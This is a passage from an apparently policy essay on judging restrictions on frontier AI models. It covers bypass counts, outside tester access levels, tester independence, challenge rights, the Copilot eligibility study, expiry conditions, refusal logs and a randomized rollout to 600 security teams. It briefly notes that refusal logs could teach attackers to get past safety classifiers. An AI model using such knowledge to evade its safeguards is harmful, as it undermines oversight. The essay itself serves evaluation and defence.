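Reports from competitors can still mislead, because the number of known flaws depends on how hard people look. Suppose two models each have 20 equally serious bypasses, and each week of testing has a 10% chance of finding any particular one. On average, one week of testing would find two bypasses in the first model, while ten weeks would find 20 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 13, in the second. An official who counted reports would think the second model was more than six times worse. A fair comparison would require testing every comparable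 model equally hard, including the reporting company's own.

### Reasons, outside testers and a right of challenge

If officials published their reasons for a restriction, outsiders could find a mistake in time to correct it. Without revealing their sources, officials could state which harm they expect, which other models they considered and what would persuade them to lift the restriction. If the Commerce Department had written that Fable 5 gave attackers something no other public model did, independent researchers could have started testing that claim the same day.

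Those researchers would have needed the right access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels:

| Level | What testers get | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | They can question the model and see its answers, with minimal background information | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | They also get limited access to its internal workings and substantial information | Large jumps in capability |
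| AL3 | They get full access, including the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

To evaluate a restriction, testers need to try the same tasks with and without the safeguards. Testing without them shows what an attacker could gain, which helps estimate *h*. Testing with them shows how much of that gain they block, which helps estimate *s*. Testers also need to try the nearest substitutes. In the Fable case, 100 attempts on each model in Anthropic's comparison would have produced the success rates the company left out.

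Giving testers access creates risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after the work is over. The paper draws on discussions with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. It matches each kind of access with safeguards and says whether the developer, the tester or both should provide them. For example, a tester might get only the access a task requires, for a limited time. Using such safeguards is a better answer to security concerns than refusing outside testing, although nobody has yet shown how often they would fail.

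Testers also need independence. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that CAISI, the government's testing centre, works through voluntary agreements and describes itself as the industry's main contact in government. METR gets early access and computing credits from the companies it evaluates. A tester that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid offending it, though this doesn't show that either organisation has softened a finding. Hatheway proposes funding universities and non-profits separately and having them publish their methods and results.

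Another model is a regulator similar to FINRA, the private body that oversees US stockbrokers. Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* described a plan for one that was under White House review in August 2026. Such a body could probably hire experts faster than a government agency, but it would need independent funding or strong public supervision to avoid the conflict of interest that Hatheway describes.

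A right to challenge a restriction would give the people it affects a reason to look for errors and a way to get them corrected. Developers would probably use it most, but customers who lose access and applicants who fail the vetting may have evidence that a developer lacks. If the case depends on classified material, a judge and a lawyer with security clearance could examine it in private. A restriction on a dangerous hosted model could stay in force during the challenge, but the deadline for a decision would have to be short, because a ruling after six months would be of little use to a company whose model is obsolete by then.

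### Eligibility thresholds and the Copilot study

A restriction can also produce evidence through the way the provider admits people. If the provider scores applicants and accepts everyone above a cut-off, people just above and just below it should be very similar. A sudden difference in their later work at the cut-off is then probably an effect of access. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design.

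When GitHub opened Copilot to the public in June 2022, it gave free access to developers who maintained highly ranked open-source projects. It kept the ranking formula and the cut-off secret, so developers could hardly manipulate their position. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, used this cut-off to study Copilot. They matched confidential records of Copilot use with public records of the same developers' work, identifying the developers only by pseudonyms.

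Among developers near the cut-off, free access raised the share who ever used Copilot from about 10% to 16%. The share of their activity spent on coding rose by 5.4 percentage points, and the share spent on project management fell by 10 points. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that AI let developers return to their core work.

The second figure is too large to attribute to Copilot alone. If only about 16% of eligible developers ever used the tool, those users' project-management share would have had to fall by about 62 percentage points on average to produce a 10-point fall in the whole group. Project management initially made up only about 40% of activity among developers near the cut-off. The estimate may be imprecise, or the two groups may have differed in some other way. Two of the researchers worked for GitHub and its owner Microsoft, which explains how the team got the data but is a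 reason to want the study repeated independently.

The study is still a useful precedent because it shows that a company can use an ordinary eligibility rule as a test and let university researchers analyse the results. But it measured the effect of a free subscription, and developers below the cut-off could still buy one for $10 a month. A threshold for a restricted model would create a larger difference in access.

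The Copilot ranking was hard to manipulate because it was secret, but secrecy also makes a test difficult to challenge. A vetted programme could publish its scoring criteria and let the number of available places determine the cut-off after applications close. Applicants would then know how they would be scored but couldn't aim for a score just above the cut-off.

Comparing applicants just above and just below a threshold reveals little about people far from it. Suppose 2,000 applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the threshold is 70. Only about 200 score within five points of it, and they may gain much less from the model than the best security teams do. Results for them also can't safely be generalized to attackers, most of whom would not apply under their own names.

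### Conditions, expiry dates and logs

When officials impose a restriction, they should set the conditions for ending it, just as they should decide before a test which results would change access. Two people who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. Setting the conditions in advance also makes it harder for either side to reinterpret a disappointing result.

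A condition needs a realistic target. Suppose Anthropic had promised to release Mythos Preview once maintainers had patched 80% of the open-source flaws it had reported. On the November figures, they would have had to patch about 3,440 more. At 100 a month, that would take more than 34 months even if Anthropic reported no new flaws. The company could also reach the target sooner by reporting fewer flaws. A better condition might combine an outside reviewer's count of the dangerous flaws patched with a test of whether an equally capable open-weight model already exists.

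An expiry date guards against a restriction staying in place because nobody can meet the condition for lifting it. The restriction ends on that date unless officials renew it and publish their reasons, so they have to justify it again with whatever they have learned. This is a good rule for hosted models. For unpublished weights, ending a restriction could lead to an irreversible release, so officials should at least repeat the tests before it expires.

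A fixed date also makes the effect easier to measure. If officials lift a restriction after an unusually quiet month, attacks will probably rise even if wider access has no effect, and the rise will look like a result of the change. A date chosen months earlier doesn't depend on how quiet the month was. However, attackers may wait for a known date and legitimate users may postpone work until then, so researchers should also examine the weeks on either side.

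All of this depends on records, so a provider should log from the first day who applied, who got access and when, which requests the classifiers refused, and what the user did next. Researchers could study the logs in a secure facility with names removed, much as Hoffmann and colleagues worked with pseudonyms. The logs would show how often legitimate users gave up after a refusal, but not what people did after moving to another provider. Releasing the logs in full to the public would be a mistake, because customers' requests contain private information and attackers could learn from the refusals how to get past the classifiers.

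### Admitting 600 security teams in random order

Admitting users in random order gives the clearest comparison. Suppose a provider has 600 qualified security teams and admits them in four waves of 150, a month apart. A public lottery decides which wave each team joins. Until the last wave is admitted, researchers can compare teams that have the model with similar teams that are still waiting.

The outcome could be the number of serious flaws each team fixes in a month. Because Claude and software maintainers have often disagreed about severity, outside reviewers would decide which flaws are serious, without knowing whether the team had access. For example, waiting teams might fix four a month and admitted teams five, with a standard deviation of three between teams.

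| Month | Teams with access | Teams waiting | Estimated gain per team, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 450 | 1.0 (0.45 to 1.55) |
| 2 | 300 | 300 | 1.0 (0.52 to 1.48) |
| 3 | 450 | 150 | 1.0 (0.45 to 1.55) |
| 4 | 600 | 0 | No comparison |

After one month, the provider would have good evidence that access helps defenders. By the third month, researchers could also compare the first wave with the third to see whether teams improve with practice. Waiting teams could still use public models, so the result would measure what the restricted model adds to the best available alternative.

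Researchers should keep every team in its assigned group, even if it never uses the model. The Copilot study shows that many people may ignore free access. If researchers dropped the teams that didn't use the model, they would be comparing the most eager admitted teams with all the teams still waiting.

#### Delay and fairness

The second wave waits one month for access, the third two and the fourth three, which adds up to 900 team-months. If access lets each team make one extra serious repair per month, the study postpones about 900 of these repairs compared with admitting everyone on the first day. An attacker could exploit some of the unrepaired flaws in the meantime.

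The study causes this delay only if the provider has the capacity to admit teams faster. If staff can set up only 150 teams a month, most teams have to wait anyway, and a lottery delays no more of them than a queue does. A lottery is probably also fairer than a queue, which favours teams that heard about the programme early, and much fairer than choosing companies with good political connections. If the provider could safely admit all 600 teams at once, it would need a strong reason to make 450 of them wait.

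The provider can reduce the harm from delayed access without giving up the comparison. It could admit the teams that protect hospitals and power grids before the lottery and randomise only the other 600, though the result would then apply only to those 600. A waiting team that comes under attack could get immediate access, and researchers would still count it in its original wave. The provider could also agree in advance to end the study early and admit everyone at the start of the second month if the first month shows a large gain, which would avoid half of the 900 team-months of waiting.

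#### Spillovers

An admitted team may find a flaw in shared software and tell a waiting team, which then fixes it too. If such sharing raises the waiting teams' average from 4.0 to 4.4 fixes a month, the measured gain from access falls from 1.0 to 0.6, even though the model has helped more people. A waiting team might also postpone difficult repairs until it gets the model, which would make access look more useful than it is.

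One remedy is to put teams that share code in the same wave, which would make the estimate more trustworthy but less precise. Suppose the 600 teams form 120 groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the estimate rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the interval becomes about 34% wider. In the first month it would run from about 0.26 to 1.74, which still excludes zero.

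#### The effect on attackers

The lottery doesn't show whether the restriction stops attackers, because all of the teams are defenders and the public lacks access throughout the study. The same gain of one fix a month would appear if the restriction stopped every attacker, or if every attacker had switched to another model on the first day. The study helps to estimate both *d*, the lasting value of defences, and the benefit that excluded defenders lose, but not *s*.

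It could provide a little evidence about a smaller risk, that an admitted team misuses the model or loses control of its login. If the provider finds no such case among the 600 teams, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is roughly 3/600, or 0.5%. That would still allow up to about 50 cases among 10,000 similar teams over the same period, and it covers only misuse the provider can detect.
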